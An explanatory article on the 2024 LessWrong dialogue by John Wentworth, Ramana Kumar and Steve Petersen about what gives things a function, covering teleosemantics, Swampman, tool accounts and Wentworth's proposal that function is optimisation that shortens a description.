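# What It Means for Something to Have a Function: the 2024 Dialogue between John Wentworth, Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen

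## The dialogue and the question behind it

A thing's function, or purpose, is what it is for. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and the function of a hammer is to drive nails. *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024) is a written conversation about what makes statements like these true. John Wentworth, Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen posted it in mid-July 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two connected websites for discussing rationality and AI safety.

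Philosophers call the study of functions and purposes teleology, from *telos*, the Greek word for an end or goal. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that explanations by function often look forward. A knife is sharp because its function is to cut, although the cutting comes later, if at all. Biologists went on asking what organs are for even after Descartes and other early modern thinkers, who are often said to have rejected purposes in science. In the 1960s, research into the function of the thymus led to important work in immunology. Some philosophers, including Ernest Nagel, reconcile this practice with the rejection of purposes by treating talk of functions as a convenience that scientists could in principle replace with purely mechanical description. Kumar and Petersen also want an account that fits the physical world, but neither is sure that causes alone will provide it.

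The three regularly discuss agency, abstraction, optimisation and related matters, and they introduce the post as "a snapshot of us figuring stuff out together". They joke, lose track of the discussion and revise what they said, and the conversation ends with Petersen unsure of Kumar's last point and hoping to return to it another time. The main new idea comes only about halfway through, when Wentworth proposes that a thing has a function if the shortest way to describe it is as the result of optimising for something.

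Wentworth works on how agents form concepts. *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, gives conditions under which one agent can translate its concepts into those of another agent that has learned a different model of the same environment. Kumar is a computer scientist with a Cambridge doctorate. In his Gates Cambridge scholarship profile, he describes using computers to formalise mathematics and building logical models of computer systems to make them safer, and says computers have a lot to teach about meaning. He later co-wrote *Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on what makes a system an agent. Petersen teaches philosophy at Niagara University and researches how physical creatures, biological or artificial, can think better. He told the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on AI risk, that he hopes to connect technical AI safety with related, older philosophical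 problems.

### From mistaken thoughts to functions

Petersen approaches functions through the fact that thoughts can be wrong. Anyone who wants to fit the mind into the physical world has to say which physical fact makes a brain state about cats rather than about dogs or nothing. A natural first guess is causal correlation, meaning that the state is about cats because cats cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the simplest version the crude causal theory. On that theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if a cat's presence causes every occurrence of the state.

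The theory runs into trouble when Joan mistakes a small fox for a cat. A fox has now caused the state, so the theory implies that the state meant something like "cat or small fox" all along, and that Joan was right. The same reasoning makes every apparent mistake correct by adding its cause to the state's meaning. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in these meanings.

Petersen's own example is Santa Claus. A brain can represent Santa even though there is no Santa to cause anything in it. Petersen specifies that he means Santa himself, not stories or pictures of Santa, which exist and affect people. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the puzzle to Roderick Chisholm, who argued in 1957 that a physical relation needs something at both ends. If Andrew kisses Kate, both of them must exist, but Billy can love Santa even though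 Santa doesn't exist.

A reader's comment below the dialogue extends the complaint to two more technical theories. In information theory, a signal is a string of bits, neither true nor false. In signalling games, which model how senders and receivers settle on a code, a signal means whatever the receiver infers from it, so a lie that the receiver sees through is no different from a true statement.

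The argument from here to functions has four steps:

1. Whatever can represent can also misrepresent. A state is the belief that today is sunny only if it is false on days that are not sunny. Many philosophers regard this as essential to representation, though there may be odd exceptions, such as a state that means "something or nothing" and so could never be wrong.
2. Misrepresentation requires a standard that the state can meet or fail. Philosophers call the existence of such a standard normativity. Kumar's way of putting it is that a thought is "supposed to" track its object, and that something which merely exists, with nothing it is supposed to match, does not represent. The standard also has to be one that a thing can break. Petersen recalls a lecture in which the philosopher Peter Railton contrasted real norms with the old Windows solitaire game, where the program snaps an illegally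 placed card back to where it came from.
3. Functions bring standards with them. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why it makes sense to call the gland defective.
4. A brain state might therefore owe its meaning to its function. This is teleosemantics, the theory that a state represents something because its function is to track that thing. When the state occurs without the thing, it has failed at its job, much as a heart can fail at pumping.

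The standards that come with functions are not moral ones. Wentworth notes that the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus presumably has a function in getting the virus into cells, so in one sense it "should" do so, though in the moral sense the virus should die out. Defenders of teleosemantics likewise take these standards to be descriptive. They need to, because deriving moral or practical "oughts" from biological facts would run into David Hume's warning against deriving what ought to be from what is. Petersen still finds the normativity "suspicious". He says it is contentious whether nature contains any fact about what even a heart is supposed to do, and the whole argument depends on such facts existing.

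His example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing crosses its field of view. It usually catches a fly, but sometimes it catches a piece of floating debris. The crude causal theory would have to include debris in the meaning of the frog's visual signal. Teleosemantics can treat catching debris as an error. Natural selection shaped the mechanism because it caught flies for the frog's ancestors, so its function is to catch flies.

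This works only if the function is definite enough, because an account of meaning built on functions can be no more exact than those functions. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, takes the frog's signal to mean that there is frog food at a certain place and time. But someone could also describe the mechanism as a detector of small, dark, moving objects, in which case a frog that swallows debris has made no error. Fred Dretske found the same difficulty in ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them down toward sediment without oxygen, where they thrive, but a person with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. When that happens, the bacteria's magnets have given a false signal if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but a correct one if it is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

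Santa is a harder case than the frog. Nobody's ancestors ever benefited from tracking Santa, so past success at tracking him cannot give a thought about him its content. The earlier version of the encyclopedia entry gives a partial answer. It says that a red detector that sometimes fires when nothing red is present already represents, in a small way, a red thing that does not exist, but that a full explanation would need more.

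### Two senses of "why" and the intentional stance

Kumar suggests setting meaning aside and working on function, which he thinks may be the simpler problem. He states it using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*. Bij de Weg (2018), in *Why it happens*, quotes Dennett's two examples. Someone who asks why ice floats wants to know *how come*, meaning what it is about freezing that makes ice less dense than water. Someone who asks "Why are you handing me your camera?" wants to know *what for*. Bij de Weg notes that "how come?" is about what happened before, while "what for?" is about what should follow. For floating ice, the first question has an answer but the second doesn't, unless someone designed the laws of nature for a purpose.

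For a camera handed to a friend, both "how come?" and "what for?" have answers. The puzzle is how a world in which only "how come?" had answers at first came to contain things for which "what for?" has an answer too. Kumar also wonders whether facts about what things are for supervene on facts about how they came about, meaning that two things that came about in the same way could not have different purposes.

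Petersen replies that for Dennett, as for most defenders of teleosemantics, the answer is natural selection. The speakers also return throughout to Dennett's view of what people are doing when they attribute purposes and thoughts to things. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, one works out what the thing is made of and applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as its designer intended. For example, nearly anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only the physical stance will help.

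The third strategy, the intentional stance, is to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs. This works on people almost all the time, and also on clams, chess computers and, in a modest way, thermostats. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the full sense, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988).

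Petersen takes Dennett to hold a matching view of functions, that nothing *really* has a function, whether it is a heart or a hammer, but that some descriptions are more apt than others. His example is the ancestors of wings. At some stage these limbs helped an animal balance or gather seeds, and later they helped it glide. No deep fact settles when gliding became their function. But an observer who treats them as a sign that the animal might glide will predict its behaviour better than one who treats them as a sign that it needs to squeeze through small spaces.

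An apt description doesn't by itself explain why it is apt. Dennett himself distinguishes having a good strategy from "knowing why it works". If astrology did predict some people's lives, he remarks, one would still want to know why. Similarly, if it is useful to treat hearts as being for pumping blood, something about hearts presumably makes it useful.

### Kumar's question

"Evolution" does not satisfy Kumar as an answer, because it explains how a thing came to have its function. He says, "I want to know what in itself makes it have that function." He sees being for something as a way for matter to be arranged, and a very improbable one. Evolution and design explain how such arrangements come to exist, but not what it is about them that amounts to having a function. How a heart works is a matter for physiologists. Kumar is asking a more general question, "How does having a function work?"

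He leaves open whether the answer lies wholly in the matter or also requires an observer, a designer or someone who wants an explanation. But he rules out an answer that consists only of the thing's past.

Kumar says in passing that this question is "more pertinent to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. He does not argue the point, but his opening notes suggest why. An optimisation process, such as evolution or the training of a neural network, selects things by some criterion. If those things have goals of their own, he writes, one can ask how those goals relate to the criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) makes the distinction between the two central to AI safety. The paper uses "purpose" for what training optimises a system to do and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for, if anything.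 According to the paper, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure.

An engineer who knows how a network was trained therefore knows the criterion, but may still not know what the network pursues. Finding that out requires knowing what having a goal looks like in the finished system. A hammer has a function but no goals, so an answer to Kumar's question would not settle the matter for AI, though it would be a start on the same kind of problem. Petersen thinks an answer would be useful in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, where a researcher may want to say that training optimised a component for a task it does not do very well.

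### What a definition has to get right

The participants test their ideas on cases, and five kinds matter most. A definition has to imply that an ordinary heart is for pumping blood. It also has to separate what a thing is for from its other effects. Tugby quotes an example from the philosopher Edward Feser. Bear DNA makes bears large and furry, which makes them good mascots for football teams, but only the size and the fur belong in an account of what the DNA does for the bear.

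The dialogue also considers a chance duplicate, an exact copy of a person that forms by accident in a swamp and has no ancestors. Kumar is confident that its heart is for pumping blood too. Petersen shares the intuition but points out that many philosophers deny it, so defining function so that Kumar is right means taking a side in that dispute. Kumar also thinks a fact about a hammer itself makes it for driving nails, while Petersen is inclined to put the function in the intentions of the people who make and use it.

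A plain rock should have no function, however orderly its structure, even if it happens to be useful. *Discovering Agents* mentions a rock that blocks water, and warns that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake such a rock for an agent.

The last kind of case is malfunction. A stopped heart is failing to pump blood, whereas a rock, which does not pump blood either, is not failing at anything. Tugby requires any adequate theory to distinguish malfunction from the mere absence of a function. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the case of the chance duplicate. If a thing's function depends on what it can do now, the swamp heart has one, since it pumps as well as any other heart. But a heart too damaged to pump then seems to lose its function, when we want to say that it is failing to perform it. If the function comes from the heart's ancestors, the damaged heart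 keeps its function, but the swamp heart never had one.

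## Function from evolution, from use and from the thing itself

### What natural selection favoured

Most philosophers of biology who think organs can malfunction hold that a heart is for pumping blood because pumping is the reason hearts exist. Larry Wright gave this idea its first developed philosophical defence in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a consequence of X's being there and X is there because it does Z.

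Wright meant this to cover tools as well as organs, but it covers too much. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current through his body is a consequence of his grip, and his grip continues because of the current. The formula therefore implies that the function of his grip is to let electricity through his body. It also makes malfunction hard to explain, since pumping isn't a consequence of a stopped heart.

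In their selected-effect account, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dropped the requirement that the thing actually produce the effect, and named selection as the process that explains why the thing is there. Neander defines the function of an organism's part as doing what earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes and caused natural selection to favour the genes for such parts.

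Past hearts both pumped and made a thumping sound. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, and the sound came along with the pumping, so pumping is the function and the sound is a side effect. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping, because the definition depends on what earlier hearts did.

Parts can also lose functions. Penguins' flippers descend from limbs that natural selection once favoured for flight, but flying is no longer their function. Some defenders therefore count only recent selection. Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest tracing a part's line of descent and dividing it wherever selection for some effect starts or stops. A part then has the functions it was selected for in its own stretch of the line. Although all healthy hearts now pump, selection for pumping continues by weeding out mutations that would make them fail.

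Wentworth points out that evolution sometimes produces things with no function, such as junk DNA, so having a function must take more than having evolved. He is right, but this counts only against the claim that everything that evolved has a function. A stretch of DNA that spread by chance, or because it sat next to a useful gene, did nothing that caused selection to favour it. It therefore has no function under Neander's definition, which is the answer Wentworth wants. Kumar agrees but thinks there is a more direct example.

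### Swampman

Philosophers call the chance duplicate Swampman. Donald Davidson introduced him in 1987 as a copy of Davidson himself, created by lightning in a swamp. In the dialogue, Petersen imagines a copy of Kumar instead. Swamp-Kumar would ask the way to the nearest coffee shop, although he has never come across coffee. He would also say that the swamp smells terrible, and it is hard to deny that he would be thinking about the swamp around him.

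Defenders of the selected-effect account who also accept teleosemantics have to say that Swamp-Kumar's heart isn't for pumping and his thoughts aren't about anything, because he has no ancestors. Petersen calls this "not a great bullet to bite", and Kumar thinks it shows that evolution is "a red herring".

The usual defence is that a scientific theory doesn't have to fit imaginary cases. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, compares Swampman with Hilary Putnam's story about a liquid that looks and tastes like water but consists of an alien substance, XYZ. Nobody thinks that XYZ refutes the chemistry of water. It would be fake water, and Swampman would likewise only seem to represent things. Papineau presents his theory as a discovery about what actual representing creatures have in common, so it need not match everyday judgements about imaginary ones. He adds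 that this defence works only because Swampman is imaginary. If swamps really produced such creatures in large numbers, representing creatures would not all share a history of selection.

Peter Schulte objects that the comparison with water fails. Being H2O explains why water behaves as it does, but what a brain state does now depends on its present structure, whatever its history. Papineau replies that the essence of a kind has to explain why certain features occur together in its members. Swallows, insect-eating bats and dragonflies can all swoop, and all have acute senses and large beaks or mouths. This combination evolved several times under similar selection pressures, rather than being inherited from a common ancestor. Papineau thinks the same is true of systems that represent. Sophisticated eyes, for instance, evolved separately in dozens of lineages.

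This is a good defence of history as part of what unites a kind, but it helps less with Kumar's question, which is about how things that exist now operate. Papineau allows that histories of selection "might not add much" to an understanding of how representation operates today. He also says it can be productive to analyse representation in terms of functions without giving those functions a historical basis. Kumar could therefore accept everything Papineau says about kinds and still not have an answer to his question.

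Andrew Richmond, in *What Really Lives in the Swamp?* (2025), accepts the usual defence but thinks it misses a better use of the example. He treats Swampman like an experiment in which neuroscientists disable part of a brain. If the animal still performs a task just as well, and nothing else has taken over the work, the disabled part probably wasn't contributing. Similarly, the Swampman example removes the history of selection and leaves everything else in place.

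Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories would run the same tests and build the same kinds of models, and he sees no reason why the scientists studying Swampman would do worse at explaining how Swampman remembers things or finds his way about. If he is right, explanations that appeal to representation don't rely on history. Papineau's side holds that the definition of a scientific kind should follow from its role in science. Richmond argues that, on this principle, history doesn't belong in the definition of representation. Swampman can be useful here even though he isn't real, just as biologists learn how toads recognise real worms by showing them cardboard ones.

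The argument carries over to hearts fairly well. A cardiologist who knew nothing of a patient's origins could explain how a swamp heart pumps blood, and would treat it if it began to fail. A defender of the selected-effect account could answer that the cardiologist is judging it by the standard of ordinary hearts, which do have ancestors. Richmond's experiment shows that history is not needed to explain how something works, but leaves open whether it is needed to say that something has gone wrong.

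One reader of the dialogue, speaking from an AI safety perspective, doubts that a definition has to cover cases this improbable. The reader suggests that anyone who met a Swampman should conclude that they were inside a philosopher's thought experiment. Swampman's purposes would then come from the philosophers who imagined him, and so from evolution. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, also sets the case aside in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, because it depends on a miracle. Unlike Swampman, AI systems have a history. Algorithms optimised language models, people optimised the algorithms, and evolution optimised people.

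Demski adds that even if Swampman's thoughts meant nothing at first, they might soon gain meaning as his brain corrected them against what he saw. Richmond answers replies of this type by supposing that Swampman goes to the laboratory sooner.

One reader proposes ignoring Swampman for engineering purposes, which seems reasonable. But the same reader dislikes resting every purpose on biological evolution, since nobody has proved that all agency must come from it. Kumar's interest in Swampman doesn't depend on ever meeting one, because the example separates what a thing is from how it came about.

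### Makers, users and beneficiaries

For tools, the obvious alternative to evolution is that a thing is for whatever its makers or users intend it to do. Petersen tests this on a hammer whose owner starts using it only as a doorstop, asking whether it has gained a new function and whether it is still for driving nails. He thinks most philosophers would say that there is no deep fact here and that the answer depends on our intentions, but would not say this about hearts or eyes.

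Kumar, who thinks the function lies in the hammer itself, replies that the hammer was a doorstop all along. Petersen takes him to mean that it is a fact about the hammer that it would be very helpful for driving nails, fairly helpful for holding a door open and not much use for staying afloat.

Facts of this sort exist independently of anyone's intentions, but there are too many of them. A hammer would also make a decent paperweight or weapon, and a rock would hold a door as well as a hammer does. If being suited to a job is enough to give something a function, the rock has one too, and almost everything has many. A reader of the dialogue raises a different objection, writing that "A hammer is not a doorstop." This reader doubts that purpose can be independent of context, because very different materials can serve the same purpose. People can build a logic gate (a device that combines true-or-false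 signals) out of many kinds of components, so we can learn little from its physical make-up about what makes it a logic gate.

An established theory of organs comes close to what Kumar wants. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is its contribution to some complex activity of the system it belongs to. Function in this sense doesn't depend on history, so a swamp heart has a function as soon as it beats. But it does depend on which activity one chooses to analyse. Someone studying how doctors diagnose patients could say that the heart's thumping has a function in diagnosis. Defenders of the selected-effect account also object that Cummins's theory, by itself, doesn't explain what makes a part defective.

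Petersen and Kumar both ask what function a thing has "for itself", and it takes them a while to notice that they mean different things. Petersen means that a part's work benefits the system it belongs to. A heart benefits the animal it is part of. A hammer benefits only the carpenter, and we don't normally think of it as part of the carpenter. Petersen admits that he doesn't know exactly which things count as parts, since some philosophers hold that the tools a person thinks with can be part of the person's mind. Kumar means whatever fact about the hammer's matter makes it functional, rather than benefit or survival.

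Petersen's sense of function goes with a distinction between derived teleology, where something like a hammer gets its purpose from people, and original teleology, where a living thing has purposes of its own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, describes the same contrast in a long debate that compares organisms, which seem to have their purpose in themselves, with artefacts, which get it from outside.

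Petersen recalls that someone has already published a theory like his idea of benefit, but he can't remember who. His idea closely resembles the organisational account of function. In the version Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno set out in 2009, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. A heart keeps the body alive by pumping, and the body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. The thumping does nothing for the body, so it isn't a function. A rock maintains no such system, so it has no function in this sense. Swampman's heart has a function from its first few beats, because function here depends only on what the parts of a living body are doing for one another. A stopped heart is harder for the account to handle, since it no longer maintains anything.

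Other philosophers describe functions as present contributions to an organism's flourishing. Papineau discusses this view as a rival to his own but agrees that it can explain as much about present behaviour without appealing to history.

Petersen thinks Terrence Deacon's work may be the most promising of this kind, but the conversation moves on before he explains it. Deacon, an anthropologist, argues in *Incomplete Nature* (2011) that purpose begins when physical processes that would each run down alone come to maintain the conditions the others need. His simplest model is an imagined molecular system in which chemical reactions produce the material for a shell, and the shell keeps the reacting molecules together, so the system can re-form after damage.

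Petersen later found that the word "original" had covered two ideas. A purpose is original if no earlier purpose brought it about, and intrinsic if it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. In a comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, he wrote that there had been "persistent confusion" about the two, both in the literature and in his own thinking.

The hammer's purpose can't be original, because it came from the purposes of the people who made it. It could still be intrinsic, if the hammer would be for driving nails whatever anyone thought of it. Kumar grants that the hammer had a designer and claims only that it also has its function in itself, so showing that the function is derived doesn't refute him. In the same comment, Petersen says it would be great to have a theory of function that didn't rely on history. He writes that it has turned out to be "challenging", "but maybe not impossible",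 to find a purely structural fact that determines what a thing is supposed to do, even when it fails to do it.

Demski doubts that the search for original purposes is worth much. If having a purpose means being the product of optimisation, then human purposes derive from evolution just as a hammer's purpose derives from humans, and only natural selection could be an original source. He thinks people's goals do differ from a hammer's purpose, but not because they are original.

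### Tools and the gaps in plans

About three weeks before the dialogue, Wentworth posted another answer to the question about hammers, *What is a Tool?* (2024). David Lorell probably co-wrote it, since it uses "we" throughout and its sequel says that "David" and "John" lean toward different views on one point. The post begins with how people solve problems. Someone planning to drive from San Francisco to Las Vegas may choose the main roads but not where to stop for petrol. This leaves a gap in the plan, which is a smaller problem that the planner expects to be able to solve later.

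Many different plans have similar gaps. Repairing a chair and opening a radio both involve removing screws, so the two gaps belong to one cluster of problems that people can solve in much the same way. A tool is something that makes such a cluster relatively easy to solve. A screwdriver is for turning screws because it makes the screw-turning gaps in people's plans relatively easy to fill.

The definition implies a standard for good and bad tools. People can leave gaps in a plan only if they can fill each gap without disrupting the rest. A screwdriver that sprayed flames out of the back would turn screws, but it would be a bad tool for building a wooden house. In a similar example from a reader of the dialogue, someone leaves a hammer in a machine's gears and it breaks them. Breaking gears doesn't become the hammer's function, because a hammer's function applies only when a person is wielding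 it.

People also tend to agree about what tools are for, and Wentworth and Lorell try to explain why. Someone who can't tell what an odd object is for will often understand after seeing another person use it once. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that what people recognise must lie at least partly in how others use the object, "not just properties internal to the tool itself". They also conclude that the observer must already have had the relevant cluster of problems in mind, since one example is often enough to connect the object to it. If different minds sort problems into the same clusters, they will agree about what a tool is for after seeing very little. Much of Wentworth and Lorell's other work is about the related question of when different agents will form the same concepts. They have part of an argument that minds will share clusters, but call it "a wide-open problem" whether minds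 will find the same gaps in their plans to begin with.

On this account, Kumar is wrong about the hammer, or at least gives only part of the answer. A hammer's shape and weight explain why it makes nails easy to drive, but driving nails is its function only where people have plans that involve nails. The account also deals well with the rock. A rock becomes a doorstop when a family keeps it beside the door to hold it open, because it then fills a gap in their plans, which a rock on a hillside does not.

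The role of gaps in plans puzzled one reader, who wrote that people who had never heard of screwdrivers would hardly plan to separate two tightly fastened pieces of metal and assume they could work out how when they got there. People seem to leave that gap because they already have the tool. Wentworth and Lorell partly anticipate this point. They write that owning a screwdriver leads people to make more plans that involve screws, and that a new tool can create a new cluster of problems. That explains how tools and plans develop together, but it makes it harder to say that the cluster came first and gave the tool its function.

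The account has a more basic limit for the dialogue's purposes, because it needs someone who makes plans. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to mathematical proof techniques and even to markets and governments, but it doesn't cover hearts, because no planner left a gap for them to fill. The sequel, *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), which Wentworth posted three days later, proposes that an AI system is corrigible insofar as it is useful to think of it as a tool. Corrigible roughly means that the system's users can see what it is doing and correct it.

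### Whether there is a fact to find

Petersen reads Dennett as denying that anything *really* has a function, whether a heart or a hammer. This removes the contrast that most philosophers draw between them. If nature doesn't determine the function of either, a hammer's purpose has no original teleology to derive from.

Petersen's example of proto-wings also raises a difficulty for the selected-effect account. Suppose the limbs first steadied the animal as it ran, and also slowed its falls slightly. Selection would favour them almost entirely for balance at first, and mainly for gliding many generations later. Neander and Rosenberg's method would divide the line of descent where selection for gliding starts, but no single generation is the obvious starting point.

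The gradual change doesn't by itself show that functions depend on interpretation. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but there are still children and adults. A defender of the selected-effect account can accept that the boundary is vague and still insist that an albatross's wings are for flying. The frog's visual signal gives Dennett better support, because several descriptions of its function fit its history equally well, even though that history is settled.

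Petersen notes a drawback to giving up deep facts about function, which is that on this view there are no deep facts about what thoughts mean either. Dennett is "happy enough to buy this". Kumar isn't, and Wentworth looks for a way to keep observers in the account of function while still asking about the thing observed. He suggests a jigsaw puzzle as a clearer example than the hammer. He guesses that many kinds of alien minds would look at the pieces and think they were supposed to fit together. Fitting together would then be their function in Dennett's sense, but that leaves open what pattern in the pieces all those minds are noticing. Petersen doesn't share the intuition. He suspects that people see a purpose in the pieces because they already know that somebody designed them.

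## Function as the shortest description

### From the pieces to the pile

Petersen answers the jigsaw example with a case where nobody made the pieces. Suppose he spent decades travelling the world to find large pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. He doesn't feel that these pieces are *supposed* to fit together.

Wentworth replies that the driftwood had no such purpose while it was scattered among the world's other driftwood, but that once Petersen throws the pieces together, the pile has the function of fitting together. Petersen agrees, but thinks this makes the purpose depend on the collector's intentions, so it is no longer intrinsic. Wentworth thinks the purpose is still intrinsic, but belongs to the pile, or to the whole puzzle, and not to the individual pieces.

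Petersen then asks whether the same pieces would be supposed to fit together if no one had collected them and they had washed up in a loose pile by chance. Wentworth says that on any intrinsic account the answer must be yes, so the collecting only explains how the first pile came about.

Finally, Petersen spreads the pieces further and further apart and asks how close they have to be. Wentworth treats this as a matter of degree. A pile of pieces that fit perfectly is many orders of magnitude more likely to come from someone who wanted them to fit than from chance. As the pieces spread out, that difference in likelihood shrinks, until they look like any other driftwood.

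### The compression definition

Petersen likes this answer because he already favours standards based on compressibility, meaning how briefly one can describe something. But he points out that a rock is compressible too. Its internal order is what sets it apart from its surroundings, and nobody optimised it for anything. Wentworth therefore proposes a narrower test in the dialogue. Sometimes the shortest program that generates some data has this form:

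argmax over *x* of objective(*x*), subject to constraints(*x*)

An argmax program outputs the *x* that scores highest on a stated objective, out of every *x* that the constraints allow. If a program of this form can describe the data in far fewer bits than programs of other forms, Wentworth calls the data well modelled as optimised for that objective. In the driftwood case, *x* is a pile of wood and the objective is for the pieces to fit together without gaps. He admits that it is a "nontrivial claim" that an argmax shortens the description of the pile.

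Nobody in the dialogue applies the test to a heart, but it seems to give the right answer. Someone who expects a heart to be good at pumping blood will expect valves that stop the blood from flowing backwards, while someone who expects it to be good at thumping won't. The test doesn't depend on ancestry, so Swampman's heart passes if an ordinary heart does.

Wentworth had already connected optimisation with short descriptions in a 2021 post called *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. It starts from the fact that an efficient code uses short strings for common things. Morse code, for example, has a single dot for "e" and four signals for "q". If a model *M* gives a state *X* the probability P(*X* | *M*), the best code for that model uses −log₂ P(*X* | *M*) bits to describe *X*. Wentworth proposes that optimising the world means moving it into states with short descriptions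 in some chosen code. Suppose the code has short strings for worlds with a finished house and long strings for worlds with piles of timber. Builders who turn the timber into a house then shorten the description of the world.

In a finite world, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility, where a utility function *u* gives each state a number for how desirable it is. For any *u*, one can choose a model *M*₂ such that

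log P(*X* | *M*₂) = α*u*(*X*) + β

Here α is any positive number, and β is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Better states have higher probabilities under *M*₂ and therefore shorter codes, so maximising expected utility also minimises the expected length of the description.

In the 2021 post, the code is fixed and the optimiser changes the world to suit it, whereas in the dialogue Wentworth takes the world as fixed and asks whether some objective gives a short description of it. An objective can show that something has a function only if the objective is itself short, because every possible state is the best one according to some utility function, such as one that rewards only that state.

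### A route with twelve stops

The dialogue contains no figures, so this example is invented. A van starts at a depot, makes 12 stops and finishes at a garage. The stops can come in 12! = 479,001,600 different orders, so specifying the driver's order takes log₂(479,001,600) = 28.8 bits. Suppose the driver took the shortest route, and the phrase "shortest total distance" takes 10 bits for someone who has the map. The argmax program then describes the route in 10 bits, saving 18.8 bits.

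Most real routes are good but not perfect. If a route is in the best fraction *q* of all the orders, the objective narrows the choice to *q* × 12! routes, and specifying which one takes another log₂(*q* × 12!) bits. Ignoring the few bits needed to state *q*, the objective saves log₂(1/*q*) − 10 bits.

| Description of the route | Cost in bits | Saving in bits |
|---|---|---|
| List of the stops in order | 28.8 | none |
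| The shortest route | 10 | 18.8 |
| One of the best millionth (479 orders) | 10 + 8.9 | 9.9 |
| One of the best thousandth (about 479,000 orders) | 10 + 18.9 | none |

A typical random order is about halfway down the ranking. Stating the objective then takes ten bits and saves only one, so it is shorter to list the stops.

Wentworth suggests that quantilisation may be a better model than a strict argmax, because people and processes rarely optimise "all the way". Quantilising means choosing at random from the best fraction *q* of the options. Petersen says he would want to see details, and the formula above gives them for this simple case.

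Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had already used log₂(1/*q*) in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure how strongly a process has optimised something. Here *q* is the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred. Yudkowsky also required that stating a mind's objective shorten the whole message about what happens, including the description of the objective. Otherwise, there is no benefit in treating the thing as a mind. For example, it doesn't help to say that a coin wants to land heads if one can simply say that it always does.

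This requirement rules out made-up objectives. "Be this very order" fits any route perfectly, but takes as many bits to state as the list of stops. "Any order will do" is very short, but specifying the route then still takes the full 28.8 bits. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a LessWrong post, deals with both in its measure of how much better a purpose describes an agent than a procedure does. The measure is the complexity of the agent's behaviour minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises. The second figure includes the bits needed to pick out that behaviour from all the others that would maximise the same function. An AI system that turns everything to making paperclips would score extremely high, while a pocket calculator scores close to zero because its goal could only be to give the answers it gives.

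How much the objective shortens the description also depends on what one already knows. Someone without the map would have to include the positions of 14 places, which is 28 numbers. Even at four bits each, these take 112 bits, so the objective doesn't shorten the description for that person. Wentworth accepts this dependence, and Kumar and Petersen go on to discuss whether functions then differ between observers.

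*Discovering Agents* identifies a weakness in compression-based definitions of agents that also applies here, which is that when there are very few options, there is nothing to compress. Three stops have six possible orders, and specifying one takes 2.6 bits. Using a 10-bit objective instead would always make the description longer, however carefully the driver planned the route.

### Rocks and the laws of physics

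Petersen objects that he could compress a rock much further if he knew the initial conditions and physical laws that led to its formation. The initial conditions of the universe and the laws of nature plausibly give the shortest description of everything. He also suggests a reply, that a being with unlimited computing power could predict rocks, driftwood and people from physics alone, but we can't, and for us an optimisation may give the best compression available.

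Wentworth then raises another problem with his own definition, which is that physics itself has the form of an argmax. Physicists can calculate a number called the action for every path a system might take. In the simplest cases, the system takes the path with the smallest action, which is known as the principle of least action. Under his definition, everything, including rocks, would therefore be optimised for least action.

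His answer is to count only the further saving. Someone who describes a rock already knows physics, so least action is part of the background and is not included. Much is still unknown, such as the initial conditions, and the test is whether another argmax shortens the description of what is left. One does for the driftwood sphere, but there is no obvious candidate for an ordinary rock. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict that it follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained.

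Orseau and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a working test. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and calculated whether its path looked more like a device's or an agent's. A device's next move depends on its last move and whatever is in front of it, while an agent heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was shorter by the equivalent of 28 bits. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was shorter by about 10 bits. The agent description was also shorter, by nearly 17 bits, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. This supports Wentworth's remark about quantilisation, since a goal can be the better description of a path that is far from perfect.

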